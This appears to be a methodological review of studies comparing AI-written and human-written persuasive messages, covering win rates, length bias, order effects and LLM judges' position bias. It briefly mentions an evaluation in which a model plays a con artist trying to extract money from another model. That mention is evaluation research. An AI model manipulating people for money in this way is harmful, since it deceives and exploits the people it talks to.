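OpenAI doesn't say how it treated ties, which can also change this kind of figure a lot on a five-point scale. For example, if half the AI replies score 5 and half score 4, while half the human replies score 4 and half score 3, a random AI reply beats a random human reply 75% of the time and ties 25% of the time. The result is 75% if only outright wins count and 87.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

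The strength of the human baseline is also unclear. OpenAI describes the human replies as persuasive but doesn't say whether each had earned a delta, meaning it had changed someone's mind. If they all had, the 80% to 90% result would be more impressive. However, the evaluators were judging replies to a stranger's opinion and didn't have to give up a view of their own.

OpenAI concluded that o1 writes about as persuasively as people do and doesn't outperform the best human writers. It reserved the term "superhuman" for scores above 95%, a threshold meant to identify models that are far better than nearly all human replies. In their advertising study, Meguellati and colleagues describe a win rate of 59.1% as superiority, by which they mean only that the AI ad won more than half the time. The two percentages measure different things, and such labels mean little unless readers know the standard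 behind them.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI did compare models with people side by side. Forty-six biology experts compared its models' answers with those of other experts, which OpenAI had formatted to reduce differences in style. The unrestricted o1 won 69% of comparisons on ease of understanding. A persuasion test designed this way would have supplied the missing human comparison.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these tests. The company said it would instead handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

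OpenAI's other persuasion tests in the card had no human judges. In one, a model playing a con artist tried to get money from GPT-4o. Such tests are easy to repeat, but their results can depend on the test chosen. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared nine automated tests on the same fifteen models. Tests of rational persuasion produced moderately similar rankings, but the rankings from manipulation tests did not agree with those or with one another.

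### Fact-checks and product descriptions

The AI did better against professionals in a test of fact-checking articles. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared fact-checking organizations' articles with ones that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote about the same false claims. Ninety-nine Americans each read five pairs in shuffled order, without knowing that AI was involved. They rated their preference on a seven-point scale, so they could report no preference or a strong one.

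In 306 of the 495 responses (61.8%), people found the AI article more persuasive. They favored the human article in 29.1% and neither in the rest. Excluding ties, people preferred the AI article 68% of the time. They strongly preferred the AI article in 125 responses and the human one in 41.

Zhou and colleagues controlled for length more carefully than most. The full set of human articles averaged 765 words, while the AI articles averaged 335, even though the researchers had requested about 800. They therefore used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs of similar length, so readers can't have preferred the AI articles simply for their length. However, the human fact-checks they used were unusually short and may not be the organizations' best work.

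The human articles also responded to claims from February to July 2020, early in the pandemic. The models came later and could draw on what scientists had learned since, so some of the AI's advantage may come from hindsight.

People gave nearly the same answers to all three survey questions, favoring the AI article 308 times for clarity, 307 times for including the necessary information and 306 times for persuasiveness. Many respondents may have formed one overall impression and repeated it. In their comments, they praised the AI articles as focused, calm and professional, and described some human ones as angry or cluttered. Zhou and colleagues warn that references to reputable sources made the articles seem more professional even when the citations were wrong or invented. They didn't check the articles' accuracy, so their results show only which articles people found more appealing.

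*AI-AI Bias* (2024) is mainly about whether language models prefer text by other models, but it also includes a smaller experiment in which people chose between AI and human descriptions. For products, people clearly preferred the human descriptions, choosing them 185 times to GPT-3.5's 94 and 138 times to GPT-4's 59. For academic papers, they chose the AI descriptions more often, by 114 to 100 for GPT-3.5 and 167 to 88 for GPT-4.

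Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 30% of comparisons for products and 65% for papers. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, its sample small and its human baseline "best-effort", so neither figure is precise. Still, GPT-4 did much worse on products than on papers, so a result about phone ads may not apply to AI writing in general.

### Students against AI in debates

In August 2026, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues) reported a larger test of political argument, in which 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The set-ups used GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the model alone, several AI agents sharing the work, and those agents with a database of arguments.

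The researchers then showed people two four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which "Speaker A" argued more persuasively, with the option to call a tie. Speaker A took the same political side in both excerpts. The 3,234 judges, all in the UK, made 9,702 judgements, about half of which (4,914) compared an AI with a student.

All nine AI set-ups ranked above all 13 students. If the source made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 500,000 times. The set-ups aren't independent, since they share three underlying models, but even three entrants would all rank above 13 students by chance only once in 560 times. Robinson and colleagues don't give an overall win rate. Readers can't calculate one from the published strength scores, because rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 removed the information about how often one debater beat another.

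The human baseline is the obvious weakness. The students wrote live under a 30-minute limit, with at most five sentences per turn, and some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The AI debaters also mostly faced other AI systems, while the students faced both AI systems and fellow students, so a speaker could look better or worse in an excerpt partly because of the opponent.

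Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters by who won under formal rules of argument, and the students did much better on this ranking. One student came first, although the judges had placed the same student 15th for persuasiveness. The researchers conclude that the models are more fluent than logical. The evidence for this is limited, because a debate ended when one side conceded or withdrew its claim, and each AI decided whether it had done so. A model that conceded too readily would therefore rank low even if it reasoned well.

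Individual judges often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study where 288 people compared AI-written arguments about banning single-use plastics. Two judges of the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, the rate expected if judges split about 67% to 33% on every pair.

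Two AI arguments on the same topic typically produced a more lopsided split than the 59% to 41% split between the AI and human ads. The choice of which AI text to test can therefore matter more than whether an AI or a human wrote the text, so the result of a study with only four pairs could easily change if it used different texts.

### The paired studies compared

The win rates below don't all measure the same thing. In *LLM-Generated Ads* and *AI-AI Bias*, people chose the ad or description they preferred, while in the other studies they chose the more convincing or persuasive text. The newest models in the table, including GPT-5, generated the Study 2 ads, and considerably stronger models were available by late 2026.

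| Study | Texts compared | Respondents | Human baseline | AI win rate | Order control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullison and Fu | 6 pairs of vaccine messages | 138 | Mostly health agencies | Not reported | Fixed order for each pair |
| Palmer and Spirling | Arguments on US politics | Mechanical Turk workers | Crowd workers | About even | – |
| *LLM-Generated Ads*, Study 1 | 4 one-line ads shown together | 400 | Ads from an academic experiment | 51% | Earlier exposure balanced |
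| *LLM-Generated Ads*, Study 2 | 4 pairs of ads with pictures | 800 | Makers not identified | 59% | Random order |
| Zhou and colleagues | 167 pairs of fact-checks | 99 | Professional fact-checkers | 62%, or 68% without ties | Shuffled order |
| *AI-AI Bias* | Descriptions of products and papers | Small sample | "Best-effort" | Products 30–34%, papers 53–65%, without ties | Randomized sets of pairs |
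| Robinson and colleagues | Debate excerpts, 117 AI–student pairings | 3,234 | 13 students | All AI set-ups ranked above all students | – |

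## Whether longer messages win because they are longer

An AI message that is more persuasive than a human one may also be longer, as the LLM's messages were in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Readers who don't weigh the arguments may take length as a sign of effort or of a strong case, so that padding works as well as evidence. A longer message also has room for more arguments and facts, which may persuade people on their merits. Or length may make no difference to readers, and AI messages may be longer only because an LLM with no word limit writes more than a person would. The AI message would then win for some other reason, such as clearer prose, and longer messages would tend to win even though their length wasn't the cause.

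A health department could pad its messages if readers take length itself as a sign of a strong argument, or add facts if longer messages persuade through their content. Neither would help if length is only a by-product of whether an AI or a person wrote the message.

### Equal lengths or natural lengths

Researchers can hold message length equal or leave it unrestricted. With equal lengths, a survey measures what an AI writer adds within a given space, which is the right comparison for text messages, one-line ads and other formats with a fixed limit. It also lets researchers test whether something other than length explains the AI's advantage.

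A survey that leaves messages at their natural lengths measures the effect an organization would get by using AI text unedited. This makes more sense for a web page or a letter, where an extra paragraph is acceptable. It is also better for estimating how much AI text might influence the public, because people will read that text at the length the AI wrote it.

Suppose survey respondents choose an AI's leaflets over a department's own 60% of the time when both are left at their natural lengths, but only 52% of the time when the lengths are equal. The 60% is the relevant figure for a department that would print the AI's leaflets unchanged. But most of the advantage disappears at equal lengths, so the department might get much of the benefit by asking its own staff to write more. The 60% may also overstate the advantage outside a survey, because respondents are paid to read, while people who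 get a leaflet through the door can stop after the first line.

### Do people choose the longer text?

People who compare two texts often pick the longer one. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 choices by clinicians in more than 28 countries. For each choice, a clinician picked the better of two AI answers to a clinical question without knowing which model wrote each. The preferred answers were systematically longer.

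The researchers call this a verbosity bias, but the longer answers may also have been better. In 5,168 of the comparisons, they checked which features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting the choice) to 1 (perfect prediction). Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. The two scores add up to more than 1, so the two sets of features must overlap a good deal. Clinicians probably often found the same answers clear, complete and accurate. The analysis also doesn't separate length from clarity and completeness, and a more complete answer is arguably a better one.

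Clinicians gave failing scores for accuracy to about 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may explain some of this gap, because failures were also more common when the case description was long. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons.

In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) gave language models two arguments for the same side of an issue and had each model pick the better one and justify its choice. Crowd workers then judged which justification was more persuasive in each of 204 pairs. The best predictor of a persuasive justification was whether it argued against the option the model had rejected. Length also mattered, and new information mattered less.

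Elaraby and colleagues then compared only justifications whose lengths were within 20% of each other. The more persuasive ones still included arguments against the rejected option more often, but they no longer contained significantly more new information. New information may have looked persuasive only because it tended to appear in longer texts. But the smaller sample could also have hidden a real effect. And if new information takes extra words, comparing texts of similar length removes some of the difference in information between them.

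### Reversing which text is longer

The strongest evidence that length itself sways choices comes from a follow-up experiment in *JudgmentBench*. For the main study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Lawyers preferred the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that document was also longer 99.3% of the time, so they could have been rewarding quality, length or both.

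The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again after reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent document as it was and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

T = 2 × (words in the excellent document) − (words in the weaker document)

If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,400, making it about 400 words longer than the excellent one instead of 400 words shorter.

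The excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the supposedly weaker work slightly more often. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. If L is the contribution of length and Q is everything else, including quality, then

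p before = 0.5 + Q + L

p after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives

L = (p before − p after) / 2 = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133

Q = (p before + p after) / 2 − 0.5 = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070

The excellent documents originally won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 points more than the 50% expected with no preference. Length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about two thirds, and everything else for 7.0. If the documents had been equally long, the excellent ones would have won about 57% of the time. The 95% intervals are wide (5.7 to 20.5 points for length and 0.7 to 13.2 for everything else), partly because only 12 lawyers took part.

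| Comparison | Pairs | Win rate before | Win rate after | L (points) | Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 |

L can reflect differences in quality as well as bias toward long texts. A model that writes 1,400 words instead of 600 will probably add some useful analysis, which may be why lawyers preferred the new version. If the extra content improved the weaker documents by 5 points, for example, L would fall to 10.8 and Q would rise to 9.5. If the model mostly padded the text and made it worse, L would underestimate the bias. The lawyers had also seen the excellent document before but not the new one, which might have affected some choices.

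In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length didn't make lawyers reliably more likely to choose the longer document. The higher-level document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). If lawyers were rewarding the extra content, one might expect 2,000 more words to have a larger effect than 200. They may instead have used length as a cue, assuming that the longer document was more thorough. This evidence is only suggestive, because pairs with large gaps may have involved different legal tasks.

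None of these were persuasion tasks. The lawyers judged the quality of professional work, where thoroughness is often part of the job, and the documents were far longer than a vaccine tweet or a campaign text, so the size of L can't be applied to persuasive messages. But the experiment does show that much of a clear preference between two texts can be associated with length, even when experts are choosing.

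### AI texts that won without being longer

Length can't explain every AI win. In the fact-checking survey by Zhou and colleagues, readers usually found the AI article more persuasive, even though the AI articles were shorter on average (334 words versus 351).

Articles of equal length can still differ in content, though. A direct article can fit more relevant facts into 330 words than a rambling one, and readers did praise the AI articles for leaving out unnecessary detail. Some readers may also have skimmed. Five pairs came to about 3,400 words, or roughly 14 minutes at an ordinary reading speed, but the researchers accepted anyone who spent more than five minutes.

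Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, give an example where reviewers preferred AI texts that were shorter than the originals. They asked language models to improve student essays and other argumentative texts. Across four models, the average length fell 16%, from about 2,116 characters to 1,779. The models merged sentences and used longer words, and rarely deleted whole passages. Two reviewers then compared originals with rewrites by one of the models, Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

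The 79% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two reviewers, both with a background in computer science, who agreed on just 65.83% of the texts. If each had picked the rewrite at random 79% of the time, they would have agreed on about 67% of the texts (0.79² + 0.21²). Both seem to have generally preferred the rewrites without agreeing on which ones were better.

Some of the preferred rewrites may also have been longer than the originals. The collection included very short arguments in English and German, which the models lengthened by about 40% on average. The agreement figure equals 79 out of 120, which is consistent with six sets of 20 texts, including two sets of these short arguments. Up to a third of the comparisons may therefore have involved texts that the models usually lengthened. Huber and Niklaus don't report the reviewers' preferences separately for lengthened and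 shortened texts.

The direction of the changes still makes sense, because an instruction to improve a text can make it longer or shorter, depending on what the person wrote. A student essay often contains repetition that an editor can cut, while a very short argument may need more detail.

### Do longer messages change more minds?

Long before LLMs existed, psychologists tested whether longer messages shift people's own opinions. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came close to isolating length as a cue by varying the wording but not the arguments. In their study, 120 students read an interview in which a speaker gave three arguments against preserving the environment. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 77. People in a pretest had rated the two versions as similar in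 strength.

A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. Among the third who listed least, the long interview moved opinion about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale. In the other two thirds, the difference was 0.2 points or less. Students rated the speaker in the long interview as more expert, but they didn't rate the long arguments as more valid.

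These findings suggest that length works as a cue mainly for people who know too little to judge the arguments. Length had a significant effect on the 39 least informed students, but its effect did not differ significantly across the three groups. With so few people in each group, the apparent contrast could be partly due to chance.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments instead. The 183 students read either six or two arguments for an unpopular idea, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Six arguments moved opinion by 2.67 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 1.47 for two. When an interviewer phoned the students about ten days later, those who had read six arguments were still about 1.2 points ahead.

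Chaiken expected the extra arguments to matter most to students who believed they would have to discuss the topic later, because they had a reason to read carefully. The extra arguments added about 1.7 points in that group and 0.8 points among the rest. Only the larger effect was significant, and the difference between the two effects was not. The messages with six arguments were also longer, so some of the effect could have come from length. But among students expecting a discussion, those who recalled more arguments changed their opinions more, which suggests that content mattered. There was almost no such relationship among the rest.

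Adding arguments can also make a message less persuasive. Catapano (2023), in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, describes an earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Students with little at stake found nine more persuasive even when the arguments were weak. For students with a personal stake, nine strong arguments worked better than three, but nine weak ones worked worse. An AI that lengthens a message with weak arguments might therefore persuade more of the readers with little at stake but fewer of those with a personal stake.

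Catapano and two colleagues found another drawback in their own experiments. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. The person giving nine reasons seemed more knowledgeable, which made the post more persuasive, but also more biased, which made it less persuasive. Attitudes toward the coffee were only slightly better than with three reasons, and interest in trying it was no higher. In another experiment, with 374 people, ten positive restaurant reviews by one person worked no better than a single review.

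The restaurant result may not apply to ordinary messages. Most people expect a reviewer to post one review, so ten from the same person look suspicious in a way that a long leaflet does not. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested AI-written messages on other AI agents and found that longer ones were generally more persuasive, but that the benefit didn't increase steadily with length. Because the audience was not human, this is weak evidence about people.

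The older experiments give some support to both explanations. Extra words may help persuade readers who know little about a topic, and extra arguments help when they are good. Neither effect is large or reliable enough to justify assuming that a longer AI message won because of its length.

### Controlling for length

A word limit, like the one Gullison and Fu set for ChatGPT, is the simplest remedy, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes that telling a model to write less can make its text less persuasive. The comparison is still fair if real messages will have the same limit. Otherwise, the survey tests a weaker version of the AI than people would use.

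Models also don't reliably follow length instructions. The models in the fact-checking survey wrote less than half as much as requested. In the JudgmentBench follow-up, the researchers had to check each new document and ask again if it missed the target by more than 5%. Even when both sources stay under an upper limit, one may use all the space and the other only half. Researchers therefore need to count the words in the finished messages and report the average length for each source.

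In matching, researchers let both sources write freely, then keep the pairs whose messages are similar in length and discard the rest. Zhou and colleagues could use only about 11% of their 1,498 human articles, and those were too short to represent what fact-checkers normally publish.

Statistical adjustment can keep all the pairs. For example, researchers can add length to the Bradley–Terry model:

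ln(P / (1 − P)) = s + b × log₂(words in AI message / words in human message)

P is the probability that a respondent picks the AI message, s is the AI's advantage at equal length, and b is the effect of doubling the AI message's length relative to the human one. Suppose respondents pick the AI message 55% of the time when the lengths are equal and 62% of the time when it is twice as long. The left side is then 0.20 at equal length and 0.49 at double length, so s is 0.20 and b is the difference, 0.29.

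Separating the two effects requires the length difference to vary between pairs. If every AI message were twice as long as its human counterpart and won 62% of choices, the data would determine only the sum of the effects, s + b = 0.49. Length could explain all of the AI's lead or none of it. Adding respondents would not settle the question, because the length ratio would still be the same in every pair.

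Adjusting for length can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If an AI message persuades people because it contains two more useful facts, those facts also make it longer, and some of their effect will be attributed to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a way to remove length effects from reward models, AI systems that predict what people will prefer. The paper notes that people often favor detailed answers, so a preference for longer text may be partly genuine.

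*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, leaves a similar ambiguity. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and accounted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rank about 1.3 places better (interval 1.20 to 1.43), but the analysis can't separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for what the extra words contain.

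The clearest way to test whether length matters is to assign it randomly. The AI and the human writers each write a short and a long version of every message, and researchers randomly choose which versions each respondent compares. If the AI wins 64% of choices when its message is the longer one and 48% when it is the shorter one, the JudgmentBench formulas give an L of 8 points and a Q of 6, which implies that the AI would win 56% at equal length. Researchers can check that prediction directly using respondents who see two short or two long messages.

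This design needs twice as many messages and more respondents. It also keeps writers from choosing their own length, and stretching a good 40-word message to 80 words may make it worse. Researchers can have other people rate the arguments first, as Wood and colleagues did, to check that the long and short versions are equally strong. To tell whether extra words or extra arguments make the difference, they also need two kinds of long message, one that restates the short version's points and one that adds new points.

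## What showing a message first does to the result

Researchers can directly measure the effect of showing a message first by swapping the order of two messages, which leaves the wording of both unchanged. Length is harder to isolate because lengthening a message also changes its words. Similarly, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that researchers can estimate the effect of position on an AI judge by showing it the same pair in both orders, while corrections for most of a judge's biases rest on assumptions.

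### Why position matters

Some readers settle for the first acceptable answer. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, use Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for this habit. Finding the best option takes effort, and a respondent loses almost nothing by picking one that is good enough. They expect this mostly when a list is long and several options seem about equally suitable. Two messages make a very short list, but an AI revision and its original can be nearly equal.

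The message people read first may also set the standard for the next one. If the first includes a striking statistic, a second without one may seem thin, though readers who saw the plainer message first might not have noticed that it lacked a statistic. Krosnick and Alwin add that people think harder about early options and spend much of that thought finding reasons to choose them.

People can favor the last text because it is freshest in their memory when they answer. Krosnick and Alwin expect this when an interviewer reads a long list aloud, but not when respondents have the options in front of them. Someone comparing two tweets on one screen can look back at the first. Memory probably matters more if the texts are long or appear on separate screens.

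Some people click the first button without reading either message. Their choices depend on the page layout and would be the same for any pair of messages.

### When first or last options gain

Krosnick and Alwin tested their theory in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large US survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. About two thirds of respondents saw the qualities in the standard order, and the rest saw them in reverse.

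| Quality | Place on the standard card | Chose it | Place on the reversed card | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 13th | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 11th | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 3rd | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 1st | 16.4% |

Qualities listed early gained up to 17 points, and the shifts were generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. Assignment to the two cards wasn't fully random, since people who saw the standard order were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Order made almost no difference when the same people then picked the three least important qualities, by which point they knew the list and it was three items shorter.

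When people hear the options, the advantage shifts to the last one. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which interviewers read two options in either order. On average, an option gained 2.19 points from coming last. The last option gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first option did so in only 1.8%. They attribute the effect to the second option interrupting people's thinking about the first.

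The advantage of coming last was about 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words, and it was also larger when the question was hard to understand. The advantage averaged 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.57 among those with at least some college education. Because the effect varies so much with the question and the audience, researchers testing persuasive messages can't safely apply a correction from another survey.

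Studies of written pairs are closer to AI-versus-human surveys, but their results are less consistent. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between written proposals for regulating AI. People chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time. This didn't bias the comparison between policies, because each policy feature was equally likely to appear in either position. By contrast, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people choosing between two AI responses in random order preferred the second almost exactly half the time.

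In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that paid annotators preferred the second of two AI responses in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. The researchers suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, but they can't rule out that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings favored the second response by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%), but they don't show which explanation is right, because annotators gave them with the same two responses in front of them. Swapping the order in half of the tasks would have helped separate the effect of order from differences in quality.

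Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, tracked the eyes of ten people choosing between side-by-side descriptions of states of health, and found that they looked slightly longer at the one on the left. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, found that some web respondents are more prone than others to shortcuts, such as skipping definitions that were one click away. If that holds for message pairs, the average effect of position may reflect a strong effect on a few people and almost none on the rest.

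Showing one of two short written messages first probably gives it a modest advantage, but the effect could be absent or reversed in any particular survey.

### Separating position from source

The Bradley–Terry model needs one more term to account for order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace this version to Davidson and Beaver (1977), and statisticians use the same idea for home advantage in sport. If P is the probability that a respondent picks the AI message, then

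ln(P / (1 − P)) = d + g when the AI message comes first

ln(P / (1 − P)) = d − g when it comes second

Here d is the source effect and g is the position effect, which is positive if coming first helps a message. Even with the order swapped, d includes the effect of length and any other difference between the texts.

Take the invented survey in which 116 of 200 people chose the AI message, and suppose that half of them saw it first. Of those 100 people, 66 chose it. Of the 100 who saw it second, 50 did. The log-odds are ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66 and ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, so

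d = (0.66 + 0) / 2 = 0.33

g = (0.66 − 0) / 2 = 0.33

The AI message's own advantage (d) and the advantage of coming first (g) are equally large, at 0.33 each in log-odds. Together they gave the AI message a 66% win rate when it came first, but they canceled out when it came second, leaving it at 50%. Without the position effect (g = 0), its win rate would be 1 / (1 + e^−0.33), or about 58%.

A simple average of 66% and 50% gives 58%, the same as the model, because both effects are small. Cai and colleagues point out that the two methods generally differ. If the AI message won 95% of choices when shown first and 50% when shown second, the average would be 72.5%, but the model would give 81%. The average understates the message's strength because a message that already wins most choices has little room to gain from a better position.

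The same position effect changes the result less when one message is much more persuasive than the other. A g of 0.33 raises a message's share of choices from 50% to 58%, but from 90% to only about 93%. Surveys that compare an original with a light revision are therefore especially sensitive to order, because the two messages are likely to be similarly persuasive.

The model treats position as a small influence on every respondent's choice. The same data would also arise if 16% of respondents always clicked the first message and the rest chose the AI message 59.5% of the time, regardless of its position. Win rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though reading times might help. In this example, the two explanations give estimates that differ by little more than one percentage point.

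### What an unbalanced order does

Suppose that AI and human messages are equally persuasive, but whichever comes first wins 58% of choices. A survey has six pairs, and the AI message comes first in four of them. It wins 58% of choices in those four pairs and 42% in the other two, so its overall win rate is

(4 × 58% + 2 × 42%) / 6 = 52.7%

The AI appears to lead even though the source makes no difference. If the human message had come first in four pairs, the AI would have appeared to trail, with 47.3%.

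This error looks more convincing as the number of respondents grows. With 10,000 independent choices, the 95% interval around 52.7% would run from about 51.7% to 53.6%. The result would be highly statistically significant, and a reader who didn't know the order of the messages could easily credit it to the AI's writing.

The 58% in this example is a fairly strong but not extreme position effect. With the 55.8% that Lundgren and Tallberg observed, the same four-to-two split would give the AI 51.9%. That error is small, but so are the leads that some of these surveys report. Gullison and Fu had this same split, and their ChatGPT versions led only slightly.

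### Fixed, random and counterbalanced orders

A pair shown in a fixed order yields a single win rate, which reflects either d + g or d − g, so d and g can't be separated. Tossing a coin once per pair before the survey to set the order doesn't solve this. Over many pairs, the tosses roughly even out and the average win rate becomes fair, but six pairs are too few to rely on that, because six tosses fail to split three-to-three 69% of the time.

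Cai and colleagues prove that the position effect can be calculated even if each pair is always shown in the same order, when messages recur in several pairs. For example, if people see A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds of choosing the first message cancels the strengths of the messages and leaves 3g, where g is the position effect. Most AI-versus-human surveys can't use this method because each message appears in only one pair.

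Randomizing the order separately for each respondent gives every pair a win rate in both orders, so researchers can estimate d and g pair by pair. Chance still leaves a small imbalance. Among 200 people, the AI message will usually come first for between 86 and 114. If it comes first for 114, and messages shown first win 58% of the time, the imbalance would add about 1 percentage point to the AI's overall win rate. Researchers can remove this effect by calculating the win rate for each order and averaging the two, or by fitting the model.

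Full counterbalancing supports the same estimates without the chance imbalance in message order, and it matters most in small samples. Researchers can build one version of the questionnaire with the AI message first in half of the pairs, and a second version with the order of every pair reversed. Exclusions can still upset the balance, for example if more people fail the attention check in one version than in the other, so researchers need to report how many valid answers each order received.

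Balancing the orders removes the bias, but Krosnick and Alwin note that order still distorts individual answers, which makes them less reliable. They suggest telling respondents that the question is difficult and needs extra concentration, or making the task simpler. Holbrook and colleagues recommend routinely rotating the options, using simple language and keeping questionnaires short.

### Order across the survey

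A respondent who judges six pairs also sees them in a sequence, and balancing the order within each pair does not control for the effects of that sequence. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) distinguishes an order effect within a pair, where swapping left and right changes which option people choose, from a carryover effect, where what people saw in earlier questions changes their answer to the current one.

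The usual worry is that respondents get tired as a survey goes on. In the Gallup experiments, the last option's advantage grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or roughly 1 point over 30 questions. Among the experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, the number of questions made no significant difference, so fatigue is probably not a problem in a survey with six short pairs. Selivanova and Krabbe saw no drop in the time their ten participants spent on the last of seven choices. Neither finding covers a survey that asks people to read several long articles.

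Respondents can also learn from earlier tasks. *Newsalyze* (2021), a study of ways to show readers the slant in news articles, found that people noticed bias slightly more often in their second set of tasks, by about 3.3 percentage points. The researchers wanted this learning, but it would be a problem in a blind comparison of AI and human messages. After several pairs in which one message is full of exclamation points and urgent phrases, people may recognize the style and start responding to it instead of to the argument.

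The d and g estimates can help tell fatigue from learning. Tired people read less, so their choices should depend more on position and less on the messages. In later pairs, g would then grow and d would shrink toward zero. People who have learned to spot and dislike AI style should still read both messages, so g would stay about the same while d falls, possibly below zero.

To make this comparison, researchers need to shuffle the order of the pairs for each respondent. Otherwise the AI message in the last pair might do badly just because it is weak. They also need to vary which side the AI message appears on, since a respondent who always finds the same style on the left may notice. Another option is to analyze only the first pair each person judged, which no earlier pair can have influenced, but in a six-pair survey this discards five sixths of the answers.

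### Language models as judges

Researchers sometimes use LLMs instead of people to judge the messages, and the order of the messages affects LLMs' choices too. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, gave four models pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, only one reply had changed the original poster's mind. The models picked that reply 78% to 85% of the time when it came last, but only 31% to 38% of the time when it came first.

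Llama 3.1, the smallest of the four models, favored the reply shown second more than three times as strongly as it favored the successful reply. The order model estimates d, the preference for the successful reply, at 0.34 and g, the effect of position, at −1.15, where a negative value favors the second position.

Labruna and colleagues stopped using direct comparison and had the models score each message separately. This removes the position effect, but it wasn't clearly more accurate. Simple scoring identified the successful reply 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for direct comparison in random order. They designed a more elaborate method, which scores a message on six persuasion strategies, to improve on both.

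The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favored the first text on average, and they kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order was reversed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the LLM choices from *AI-AI Bias*, many of which were between human and AI descriptions. In the median run, the order of the texts alone decided the choice for 40% of the items.

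Newer models generally show less position bias, but not uniformly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far each one's choices departed from an even split between positions. The figures ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Asking a judge the same question again does not guard against this bias, since two of the most biased models gave almost identical answers each time because they kept favoring the same position.

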